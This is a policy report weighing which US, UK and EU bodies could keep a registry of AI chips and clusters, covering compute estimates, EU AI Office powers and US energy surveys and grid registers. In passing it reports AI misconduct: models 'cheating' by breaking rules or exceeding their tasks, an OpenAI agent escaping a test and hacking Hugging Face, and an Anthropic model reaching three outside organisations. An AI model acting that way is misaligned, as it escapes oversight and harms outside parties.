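UK AISI's skill at testing models is well documented. A minister told the Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations that could examine Mythos and Fable, two powerful Anthropic models, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's published safety document for those models lists several vulnerabilities the institute found, and so does OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. Developers test their models heavily before release, so an outsider who finds further flaws is probably very good at testing. The institute has also studied what it calls cheating, in which a model goes beyond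 its assigned task or breaks explicit rules to get a result. It found that more capable models may cheat in ways harder to detect.

CAISI's record is harder to judge. Transformer calls its staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither company's document credits CAISI with finding a vulnerability. CAISI seems to have tested one of the two Anthropic models a few days before the administration used export controls to take that model offline. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so outsiders can no longer use them to judge its work.

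Estimating computing power is closer to what a registry needs. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for AI developers give two ways to estimate the total operations in a training run. One starts from the model:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. The other method starts from the hardware:

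Training operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice.

An official can check a cluster record by using both methods. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 4,000 H100s for 66 days. By the first formula, the run took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 4,000 H100s would need about 263 days to complete the run. Finishing in 66 days would take about 16,000 H100s, so the developer may have failed to declare 12,000 chips.

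The official would need experience to interpret this result. H100s are twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer that trained in that format could have managed with 8,000 chips. Somebody who has trained large models will know which formats and utilisation rates are believable, and the institutes hire such people. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. An export licensing officer or an energy statistician would be much less likely to spot the problem. But the calculation would not show where the other chips were.

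Finding and auditing chips means identifying the hardware in a rack, matching serial numbers to records and working out whether machines in separate buildings form one cluster. The institutes appear to have little experience with this work. In August 2026 Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, urged UK AISI to set up a team for verification, meaning tools that let outsiders check claims about how a company is developing or using AI. He suggested that it begin by reviewing other groups' projects, so UK AISI probably had no such team at the time. He wrote that a paper from this work would be the first public one on verification schemes with any government collaborator. If he is right, CAISI had not published one either.

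Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology, and he acknowledges that he would benefit from government interest. He estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work on the technology full-time. That figure may be too low, but if it is roughly right, no agency being considered to keep the registry could easily hire a team of specialists. In October Narayan said that Britain could in future develop verification by drawing on its history of chip design, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

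Milton suggests that UK AISI's staff try to disguise a training run as inference (answering users' requests with a finished model), a task that would suit the staff it has now. An agency that recorded each cluster's purpose in a registry would need to know how easily an operator could do this. CAISI's advantage is that its parent, NIST, specialises in measurement. That is presumably why Al Ramiah and colleagues wanted NIST to help define which chips a registry should cover, though checking 20,000 chips against a definition is much harder than writing one.

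### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Developers usually plan the size of a training run in advance, so the AI Office may hear about a model before its training is finished.

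After notifying the Commission, a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the same category if it considers the model's capabilities comparable. Developers must keep technical documentation and show it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must include the number of operations used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy use.

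The AI Office can then request more information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. If the answers are not good enough, the office can evaluate the model, bring in independent experts and demand access to the source code. It can then require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

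A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. BIS could have sought at most $10,000 from a company that ignored its AI survey. Of the three bodies, therefore, only the AI Office asks questions that a large developer would find expensive to ignore.

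### A register of models

These powers have given the AI Office something like a register of large models, not of chips or clusters. An official could estimate a cluster's size from the number of operations and the training time, but would not learn which chips the developer had used, who owned them or what country they were in.

The total number of operations is even less informative without the training time. At 40% utilisation, a developer could reach 10^25 operations with 10,000 H100s in about a month or with 1,000 in about ten months.

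Much of the world's computing power would never appear in these files. A company that rents out chips but develops no models has nothing to report, even if its customers train very large ones, and neither does an operator that only runs other companies' finished models. The duties also apply only to models that developers put on the EU market, so a developer could train a model for its own use outside the EU without notifying the AI Office. The files describe a completed training run, so they would stay accurate even if the developer sold every chip the next day.

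The act's security rules come closest to covering chips and sites. Developers of systemic-risk models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, so the AI Office can ask how a developer secures its data centres, and some answers will probably name sites. Mondaq also describes a power to inspect companies' premises, but that power applies to certain AI systems, such as those built by the same company as the underlying model. To count chips, the AI Office would need new legislation covering cloud companies, chip owners and landlords.

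### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler may have seen some of the requests, because his firm represents AI companies in Europe.

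In one set of requests, on safety and security, the AI Office asked developers how they protected their models, whether independent evaluators had tested them and how they monitored models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in its informal talks about compliance.

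Lawyers disagree about how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must not give a misleading reply. Mondaq describes a similar distinction in the AI Act for requests about certain AI systems, but not for those about general-purpose models, where companies can be fined for not responding. The August requests were about models, so they were probably binding despite their title.

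In October, Virkkunen said that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. She was probably referring to the first set of August requests, since her topics closely match theirs. Euronews linked the requests to two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own over many steps, had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations.

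OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. Even with its new powers, it may not get everything it wants. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents at all. Both happened during the companies' own testing, and the act regulates models on the market, so it may apply only partly to what happens before release.

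### Would a compulsory registry cost an institute its access?

UK AISI and CAISI can do their work only because developers choose to help them. No British or American law obliges a company to give them an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, which shows outsiders the worst the model can do. If either institute also kept a compulsory registry and could have companies fined, the companies' lawyers might want to check everything sent to it. A company that now mentions a worrying test result in conversation might wait until the institute asked for it in writing.

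The companies with the most chips to declare are often the ones whose help CAISI most needs. Google, Microsoft and xAI all own very large clusters and have testing agreements with CAISI. If CAISI found that one of them had left 10,000 chips out of its declaration, it would have to seek a penalty and then ask the same company for early access to its next model. The company might refuse, or CAISI might overlook the missing chips to stay on good terms. Overlooking them would be worse for the registry, because nobody outside CAISI and the company would know that the count was wrong.

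The AI Office's experience partly answers this argument. On 31 July, two days before the office's powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the hacking incidents before making them public. The companies had done this voluntarily and had promised to send more information, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The prospect of large fines evidently did not stop them from telling the regulator, and it may even have encouraged them, since a company that expects compulsory questions has a reason to make a good impression first.

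The 30 or so companies that received the other set of requests are also evidence for compulsion. The AI Office had offered informal talks, which Mätzler describes as part of a very cooperative approach, but these companies had not taken part. This matters more for a registry than the behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic, because the owners most likely to hide chips are the least likely to volunteer information. An institute that relied on goodwill would therefore have good records mainly of lower-risk companies.

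But the European record is short, and some of the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Milton writes that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. If so, Anthropic shared its most sensitive model with an institute that had no power to fine it, and not with the AI Office, which was about to gain that power. The argument about voluntary cooperation would predict this, but other explanations are possible, including the British institute's reputation as a tester and Britain's close security relationship with the United States.

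The July disclosures were also much less sensitive than an unreleased model, and both companies were about to publish the news anyway. A better test will come when the AI Office first fines a developer, or when a developer has to decide whether to volunteer something that could lead to a fine. Until then, the EU case shows only that a body with strong powers can still receive some voluntary information, not that it could collect chip records and keep the kind of early access that UK AISI has.

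Remaining voluntary has not protected UK AISI's access either, which it lost for a time in 2026 because the US government objected. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. UK AISI confirmed that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, after lobbying Washington, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* calls this a reversal of the White House ban.

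A country might therefore give up compulsory records to protect voluntary access and then lose that access anyway. The argument is still a good reason not to have the people who test models impose penalties, but a weaker one for keeping the institute out of the registry altogether, since its staff could check another agency's cluster records without any role in the fines.

### Independence from ministers

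CAISI's recent history raises doubts about whether it should vouch for a national count of chips. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST now runs CAISI as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

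Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress CAISI's findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. The ban on publishing is the most relevant fact for a registry, because an administration that can stop CAISI from releasing its model assessments could also stop it from releasing a chip total that was inconvenient in a trade negotiation.

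CAISI's lack of independence from the president has not brought it much influence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, took part in the discussions when the White House first decided how to respond to Mythos, according to a Politico report cited by Transformer. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. BIS is no more independent of the president than CAISI, but its head seems to have been present when the decisions were made.

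UK AISI has been more influential. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. But this influence depends on being close to ministers, who can reorganise the institute whenever they like. Burnham moved it on his first day in office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Such turnover would badly harm a registry, because its staff need to remember which owners have stopped reporting.

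The move also put UK AISI in the Cabinet Office, which leads British AI strategy. That strategy now includes a taskforce for using AI to promote economic growth, so the Cabinet Office has more reason than a neutral statistics agency would to avoid annoying companies that might build data centres in Britain. Malaysia's trade ministry and the US Commerce Department have a similar conflict of interest.

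The AI Office is not an independent regulator either. It is part of the European Commission, which also wants Europe to have a strong AI industry. However, EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts. The Office's legal duties would be hard to remove quickly, because changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable protection.

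### Independence from the companies

The institutes depend on AI companies for staff as well as for models. UK AISI has recruited from American developers for what Milton calls a "tour of duty" in government, and he counts it as a benefit that these recruits can later support British start-ups. Hiring from companies is probably the only way a government can get people who have trained large models. It would be riskier for the agency that keeps the registry, because someone who had spent two years reading every company's cluster records could then take a job at one of those companies, knowing its rivals' records.

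Companies also have an interest in how strong their testers are. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may sincerely want better testing, and a stronger CAISI could well benefit the public, but a company is unlikely to lobby as hard for an agency that could fine it. The institutes are weakest when a developer refuses to cooperate. They can then complain to ministers or, if ministers allow it, to the public.

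The AI Office can question developers without their permission, and the Commission has added 38 staff to oversee compliance. But the office still relies on developers to estimate their own training compute, and a developer whose estimate fell just below 10^25 would have no duty to notify. The office could investigate if it became suspicious, but it has no list of clusters against which to check the estimate. A compute registry would provide that list, whichever agency kept it.

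## The US energy statistics agency's data centre survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is trying to compile the kind of list that the EU's AI Office lacks, but its purpose is to measure how much electricity American data centres use. In November 2026 it proposed surveying all but the smallest of them every year. The answers would resemble cluster records, but EIA, a statistics agency, plans to collect them under a law that would bar it from telling an export control officer or a prosecutor what a particular company had reported.

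### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

EIA first tried to survey large computing sites in early 2024, starting with cryptocurrency mines, where specialised machines compete to solve puzzles in return for new coins. Utility Dive reports EIA's preliminary estimate that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, a wide range because nobody had surveyed the miners.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed survey twice for comment and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). EIA asked OMB for emergency approval, which would let it start without waiting for comments. It argued that a rise in the price of bitcoin was encouraging more mining just as a cold snap was straining the grid. OMB agreed, and EIA began collecting data in February. Miners had to report where each bitcoin mine was, how much power it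 used and what machines it ran. This is probably the closest EIA has come to making companies declare their computing hardware.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued EIA in a federal court in Texas. They argued that there was no emergency and that some of the questions sought proprietary data. According to Reuters, they complained that the survey was rushed and invasive. A judge temporarily blocked the survey, and EIA then withdrew it and agreed to destroy any data it had collected. The agency planned to try again with a public comment period.

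EIA settled, so no court gave a final ruling on whether it may ask companies about their machines. But the case shows that a government can lose its records by collecting them too hastily. BIS also lost its cluster reports, which rested on an executive order.

### The 2026 pilots

EIA was more cautious with data centres. On 25 March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot studies, using web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies operating data centres in these places and asked each to report on at least one site.

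Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to EIA the same day to ask for a compulsory annual survey. The letter, published by Warren's office, also asked for figures comparing the energy use of AI servers with that of general cloud computing. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on 9 April that he planned a compulsory national survey but needed the pilots to find out which questions produced good data. The pilots had to be voluntary because EIA was running them under a general OMB approval for testing questionnaires.

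The pilot questions covered annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, floor area and "server metrics". EIA asked only some of the questions in each place to save companies time. It wanted answers by May and planned to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by 30 September.

EIA does not appear to have published the survey's response rate, which would help show how much an energy agency can learn from voluntary answers. A registry holder could use the list of 196 companies to start finding cluster operators in the places where data centres are most concentrated.

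### Form EIA-872

EIA proposed the national survey in the Federal Register on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go to every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt, which is low for an AI cluster. EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each filing once a year. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

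EIA would count both whole buildings and separate areas within a building, so a computer hall inside an office block could qualify. The definition also includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news service JD Supra. Including campuses makes it harder to avoid the survey by splitting a cluster among neighbouring buildings.

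Companies may not have to answer the survey. Abbey promised a compulsory survey in the April letter, but EIA did not say in the November notice whether this one would be compulsory. EIA probably has the power to require answers, because the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets it demand information from major energy consumers, and its survey of manufacturers is already compulsory. However, it describes the new survey as part of its statistics on commercial energy use, and its main survey in that field has long been voluntary for building owners.

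EIA also has not committed to counting servers or accelerators (AI chips and similar processors). The notice refers only to energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", without listing the questions. "Server metrics" in the pilots could mean the number of servers, their power use or how busy they are. EIA estimates that companies would spend 12,200 hours a year on the form in total, or less than nine hours each. BIS's 2024 proposal would have taken each company far longer. Nine hours is enough to copy figures from electricity bills and equipment lists, but probably not to describe every batch of chips.

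*Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress order EIA to collect more detailed, compulsory reports. These would separate the electricity used for computing from that used for cooling, and the electricity used for AI training from that used for inference. This would make the survey much more useful for cluster records. But a landlord who rents space to other companies may know only how much power each tenant uses, as in Malaysia, so EIA would need to question the tenants too.

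The survey would also be too slow for tracing chip shipments, although an annual survey is fast enough for electricity statistics. In 2027 EIA would collect figures for 2026, so a cluster that opened in January 2027 would not appear until the 2028 survey. BIS's quarterly notices would have covered such a cluster before it opened.

EIA must still publish a second notice and get OMB's approval for the survey. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* describes the same steps for a smaller collection, which the agency sent to OMB after a first notice in December 2025 drew no comments. A survey of 1,400 data centres will probably draw more.

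### When EIA finds an undeclared cluster

EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The act covers information that an agency collects only for statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality. The agency may use this information only to describe or analyse groups, and may not disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's consent. The act expressly rules out regulatory and law enforcement uses. An employee who deliberately breaks these rules can face five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

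Suppose that Congress has made BIS the registry holder and requires companies to declare every AI cluster above a certain size. A company leaves out a site with 40 megawatts of IT design capacity but reports it to EIA, trusting the promise of confidentiality. Its form shows that the site used 300 gigawatt-hours of electricity in the year. It also gives the site's power usage effectiveness, a standard measure of efficiency that EIA asked about in the pilots:

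Power usage effectiveness = electricity used by the whole site ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment

At a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the computing equipment used 250 gigawatt-hours. That is an average of 28.5 megawatts over the 8,760 hours in a year, or 71% of the site's IT design capacity. The site is clearly busy, but a cloud company running ordinary servers could report the same figures. EIA would recognise an AI cluster only if the form also asked about the hardware. Suppose the form does ask, and the company reports 20,000 accelerators.

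EIA does not hold the registry, so it still would not know that the company had hidden the cluster from BIS. BIS could send EIA a copy, since the act restricts what EIA shares but not what it receives. An EIA statistician could then compare the two lists and find the missing site.

The statistician could call the company to check the figures, but could not name it to BIS, the Justice Department or the energy secretary's staff for an investigation. A congressional committee could not get the name either. EIA lets outside researchers use confidential records for "evidence building" under data security agreements, according to a Federal Register notice. A BIS analyst might get access this way, but only for statistical work, and could not pass the company's name to BIS's investigators.

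EIA could publish the gap between the registry's total and the survey's. If the registry listed AI clusters totalling 10,000 megawatts and the survey found 11,000, Congress would learn that the registry might be missing about a tenth of the total. Some of the gap could come from differing definitions, so the survey and the registry would need to use the same ones. EIA would also have to withhold the figure for any state where it would reveal a single company's answer.

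BIS could then look for the missing site in other ways, such as questioning the company under its own powers or starting from grid operators' lists of large loads. The act protects what the company told EIA, but not the underlying facts. BIS would have to search without any hint from EIA about where to look.

### What confidentiality costs and protects

In the example, the company hid a cluster from BIS but told EIA about it because nobody could use the survey answer to punish the company. If Congress later let BIS read the survey responses, such a company would probably hide the cluster from EIA too.

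There is little direct evidence that the promise would work this well with AI companies. The miners' lawsuit suggests that companies care about proprietary data, but it does not show that they would have trusted EIA with a stronger promise. Some lawyers would probably advise a client with an undeclared cluster to leave it out of every government form. But most large operators have nothing to hide from BIS. Confidentiality matters to them mainly because it stops competitors from learning their growth plans and who their customers are, and it could improve their answers considerably.

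Confidentiality also protects EIA from political pressure. If a president wanted one AI company's survey responses for use in a dispute with it, EIA's staff could cite a criminal statute in refusing. By law, EIA's figures also don't need approval from any other federal official. CAISI had no such protection when the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. An EIA total would therefore be easier to believe than one from CAISI or BIS. The president still has some influence over EIA because he appoints its administrator. It would also be easier to stop EIA from collecting a number than to order a statistician to change it, since OMB could refuse to approve a question about accelerators.

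The people who want the data may want it for more than statistics. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) said the survey was needed to hold data centre companies accountable, and in particular to make sure large technology companies kept their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. EIA's totals could show whether data centres as a group were using more power than the industry had claimed, but not whether a particular company had broken its promise, so the survey may disappoint some of its strongest supporters.

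A treaty that required a register of clusters, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, would raise a similar difficulty. EIA could publish a national total, but it could not give foreign inspectors the list of sites used to calculate it without the companies' consent or a change in the law.

### A separate form without the promise

Congress could have EIA collect some of the same facts on a second, non-statistical form. The 2018 act allows a statistical agency to do this if the law authorises the collection and the agency keeps the data clearly separate and warns the public before collecting it. EIA already runs surveys without the stricter confidentiality promise, and tells respondents on some of its forms that other federal agencies may use their answers for regulation or law enforcement. EIA could use such a form to collect each cluster's site, operator, capacity and number of accelerators,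 and pass the answers to BIS.

Keeping companies' trust would be harder than the legal part. An operator would receive two forms from the same agency, one confidential and one open to investigators, with many of the same questions. EIA would have to explain the difference to 1,400 respondents, and some would probably answer both cautiously. The statistical survey would lose some of the candour that confidentiality was meant to encourage. EIA also has no inspectors to visit data centres and count chips, so BIS or another agency would still have to do the checking.

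Congress could reduce this risk by assigning the enforceable form to another body. Senator Josh Hawley's *GRID Act* (2026) would require owners of existing data centres of 20 megawatts or more that draw on the grid to apply to the energy secretary for a certificate. The secretary would examine how each site affected the cost of supplying electricity, and the resulting records would not be covered by a promise of statistical confidentiality. Another congressional proposal would have operators report their energy and water use to state governments, or to federal officials where a state had no programme. Both proposals concern resources and bills, so they would need additional questions to produce chip records.

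### Computing sites on Form 861

A new law is supposed to bring data centres into Form 861, one of EIA's existing non-statistical forms. Electricity companies file it every year to report their customers, sales and revenue, and EIA publishes most of the answers for each company. The form belongs to a group of surveys that, according to EIA's August 2025 notice, collect data from those who produce, deliver and sell electricity.

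The law is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large bill mainly about speeding up permits for energy projects. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33, and the House by 249 to 176. The House voted on 1 December. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that President Trump signed it two days later.

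商傳媒 reports that the act requires EIA to change Form 861 to cover computing sites. This is consistent with the version that senators released in September. According to The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), section 2114 of that version requires new reports on data centre load. EIA still has to revise the form before electricity companies can use it to report on computing sites.

How useful the change would be for a registry depends on how much detail EIA asks for. If each electricity company had to name its data centre customers and give their demand, BIS could compare the list with its cluster records and ask about any missing site. An electricity company has less reason than a cluster's operator to hide it. If the companies reported only the total demand of their data centre customers, BIS could use it to check a regional figure but not to find a site.

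Even a detailed list would miss some clusters. Section 2114 of the September version covers sites whose primary purpose is to house computing equipment, including sites used for AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency. It excludes equipment that is ancillary to a site's main purpose, so a carmaker could run a sizeable cluster inside its factory without the site counting as a data centre.

Electricity companies also cannot fully measure the demand of a data centre that generates its own power. Critics of the new law told Mother Jones that it would speed up the construction of such sites. If they are right, Form 861 would miss a growing share of data centres' electricity use. EIA asked data centre operators about on-site generation in the pilots and could do so again on Form EIA-872, but those answers would be confidential.

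## Registers of large electricity users and data centres in the US and Europe

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, so electricity companies usually learn of it long before it opens. They already hold some of the facts that EIA wants to collect. In October 2026 PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest US grid, got permission to gather such facts in a register of its biggest users. The EU, Germany and Norway have registers specifically for data centres. All of these sources could help the keeper of a compute registry find clusters, but none appears to record accelerators.

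### What a grid operator knows and what it can do

A developer that wants power for a data centre applies to the local electricity company, often years ahead, stating where the site is, how much power it needs and when. Engineers then check whether the lines and substations can carry the load, and the developer and the company sign a connection agreement that limits the site's demand. Once the site is running, a meter records its consumption, usually at least every hour. A cluster record could start from the resulting file, which gives the site's location, customer and electrical size.

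Applications to connect to the grid don't reliably show what developers will build. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* puts the queue of large users waiting to connect in Texas at 438 gigawatts, more than five times the record demand on the state's main grid, set in August 2023. Developers often apply in several places for the same project and build wherever they can get power first. The agency that keeps the registry could use the queue to decide where to look, but should not count a site until it starts drawing power.

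Power readings can also give clues about what a site is doing. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that when tens of thousands of chips in a training cluster started or stopped work together, the data centre's demand could jump or fall by tens of megawatts. Ordinary web servers rarely cause such swings. But hourly readings would miss these brief changes, and an operator can smooth them with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless work. A steady load therefore does not prove that nobody is training a model.

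An electricity company can also switch a site off, which BIS and the AI safety institutes cannot do. The law allows a company to cut power for only a few reasons, such as unpaid bills, danger to equipment or a shortage of power. In most US states, the local company must serve any customer who pays and meets the technical rules, although it can make large customers wait for new lines.

Even PJM has no clear right to refuse large users. Its independent market monitor asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity and interstate transmission, to rule that PJM could turn them away. RTO Insider reports that FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026 but acknowledged that the monitor had raised "very important issues".

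FERC's powers are limited too. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) notes that FERC has left retail service and the siting of data centres to the states. If Congress wanted to cut off power to data centres that hid chips, it would have to pass a law, and local electricity companies would have to carry it out.

### Texas's rules for large users and crypto mines

Most of Texas has its own grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs under the state's Public Utility Commission. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, set rules for new users of 75 megawatts or more. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first study of its request to connect to the grid and show that it controls the site. It must also disclose whether it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to change or drop this one. These rules are meant to remove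 speculative projects from the queue of connection requests, which would also make the queue a better source for a registry.

The law also requires developers to report any backup generators that could supply at least half of a site's demand. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell the site to run them or use less power. For sites connected after 2025, the electricity company must install equipment that lets it cut their supply during rolling blackouts. This gives Texas unusually direct control over data centres, but only when the grid is short of power. The law does not require operators to report accelerators, so concealing them would not break it.

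Texas also requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 megawatts to register with the Public Utility Commission if they can readily reduce their demand. The requirement comes from a 2023 law, and the commission adopted the detailed rule in November 2024. Owners report each mine's location, ownership and electricity demand, and renew the registration every year. Owners who fail to register face penalties of up to $25,000 a day. The yearly renewal should reveal owners that have dropped out of contact.

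The Texas register survived, but EIA's emergency survey of miners did not. Texas had a specific law and took more than a year to write the rule, but it also asked for less information. The rule covers only the site and its power, so the register does not record accelerators or mining machines.

Texas's definition would suit a compute registry poorly because it depends on what the owner uses the site for. Several mining companies have converted sites to AI work, which can use the same power connection and much of the same building. An owner that replaced all its mining machines with AI chips would presumably leave the register, even though a government counting AI clusters would then want the site listed. A definition based on electrical capacity would keep the site on the register.

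### PJM's register of large loads

PJM runs the grid that serves 67 million people in parts of the Midwest and in the Mid-Atlantic, including Northern Virginia. It is a private company, so it could not keep the national registry of AI chips and clusters, but FERC supervises it and can see its records. In August, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve a "Large Load Registry" and a plan to cut power to certain new data centres first in a shortage.

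FERC ruled on PJM's plan on 9 October and let it start building the register on 12 October, according to Kearney in *Une commission américaine approuve le registre des centres de données*. FERC rejected most of the rest of the plan because cutting off these users would intrude on the states' powers and might be discriminatory, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. PJM may submit a revised plan but would have to explain why data centres should lose power before other large users. For now, state officials decide who loses power first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

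PJM's proposal covers any site with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more, which PJM compares to the consumption of 25,000 to 50,000 homes. To stop companies from splitting a large site into small ones, the proposal would count facilities under common ownership within a mile of each other as one site. A company's three 20-megawatt data centres on neighbouring plots would be registered as one 60-megawatt site, but if the third were five miles away, none of them would be registered. A training run spread over distant sites could therefore go unregistered, as could a 60-megawatt campus divided among unrelated owners. PJM says it will keep working on the problem of divided ownership.

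The companies that supply the sites with electricity must file the data. For each site they report:

- a description, the service area and the points where it connects to the grid;
- its peak demand, the date each stage goes into service and the schedule for increasing its use;
- any backup generation, with its fuel and permit limits;
- the supplier's contracts with the site and its contacts at the electricity companies involved.

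PJM's list also includes any new generating capacity that the user has arranged. It has no field for accelerators, servers, computing capacity or tenants. A steelworks of the same size would also have to appear on the register.

The dates are the most valuable part for a compute registry. They would show that a data centre was due to double in size next year, much as BIS's 2024 proposal would have revealed plans for clusters six months ahead. The list ends with "additional details and contents as necessary", which may let PJM add questions through its manuals. But PJM justifies questioning retail customers on the grounds that their answers are relevant to the electricity services that FERC regulates. It could probably ask how quickly power demand changes in a hall full of accelerators, but would struggle to justify asking for the accelerators' serial numbers.

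PJM can check a supplier's figures with the owner of the transmission lines, the local distributor and the data centre. This is better than relying on one declaration, and resembles the American nuclear rule that both sides report a transfer. The data centre's competitors and neighbours also have a reason to want accurate entries, because the figures affect who pays for new power plants. In PJM's July poll, 82% of the 66 respondents agreed that registration was necessary to make data centres bear the cost of those plants.

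PJM warns that misleading statements may lead to civil penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day. These penalties come from rules on electricity markets. An operator that understated its peak demand might face them, but one that gave a false answer about its chips could argue that the answer had nothing to do with buying or selling power.

The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* describes a later proposal, from November, to use the register as a baseline for the service each large user already has. PJM would study any request for service above that baseline. This could give a company planning to expand a new reason to overstate its present demand, just as Nvidia could benefit from overstating its American sales of the H200. PJM can check such claims more easily than BIS can, because it can compare them with meter readings.

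Under PJM's proposal, state regulators, electricity companies, the market monitor and FERC could get access to individual entries, subject to confidentiality rules. The public would see totals for each area if those rules allow it. PJM does not name BIS, but Congress could tell FERC to share the entries with BIS, since statistical confidentiality does not cover them. Congress might also specify how BIS should protect the entries, since a list of large sites and their connection points would interest saboteurs and spies.

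### The reliability standards for computing sites

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, under FERC's oversight in the US. NERC is interested in data centres because of how they react to faults. When the voltage dips, a data centre's protection equipment may switch it to batteries or generators within moments. In July 2024, a fault on one line in Northern Virginia led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, leaving the grid with too much power. PJM proposed rules out of a similar concern after an incident in its region on 22 July 2026.

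In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other "computational loads" (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC filed proposals with FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposed standards cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). FERC must approve them before they take effect.

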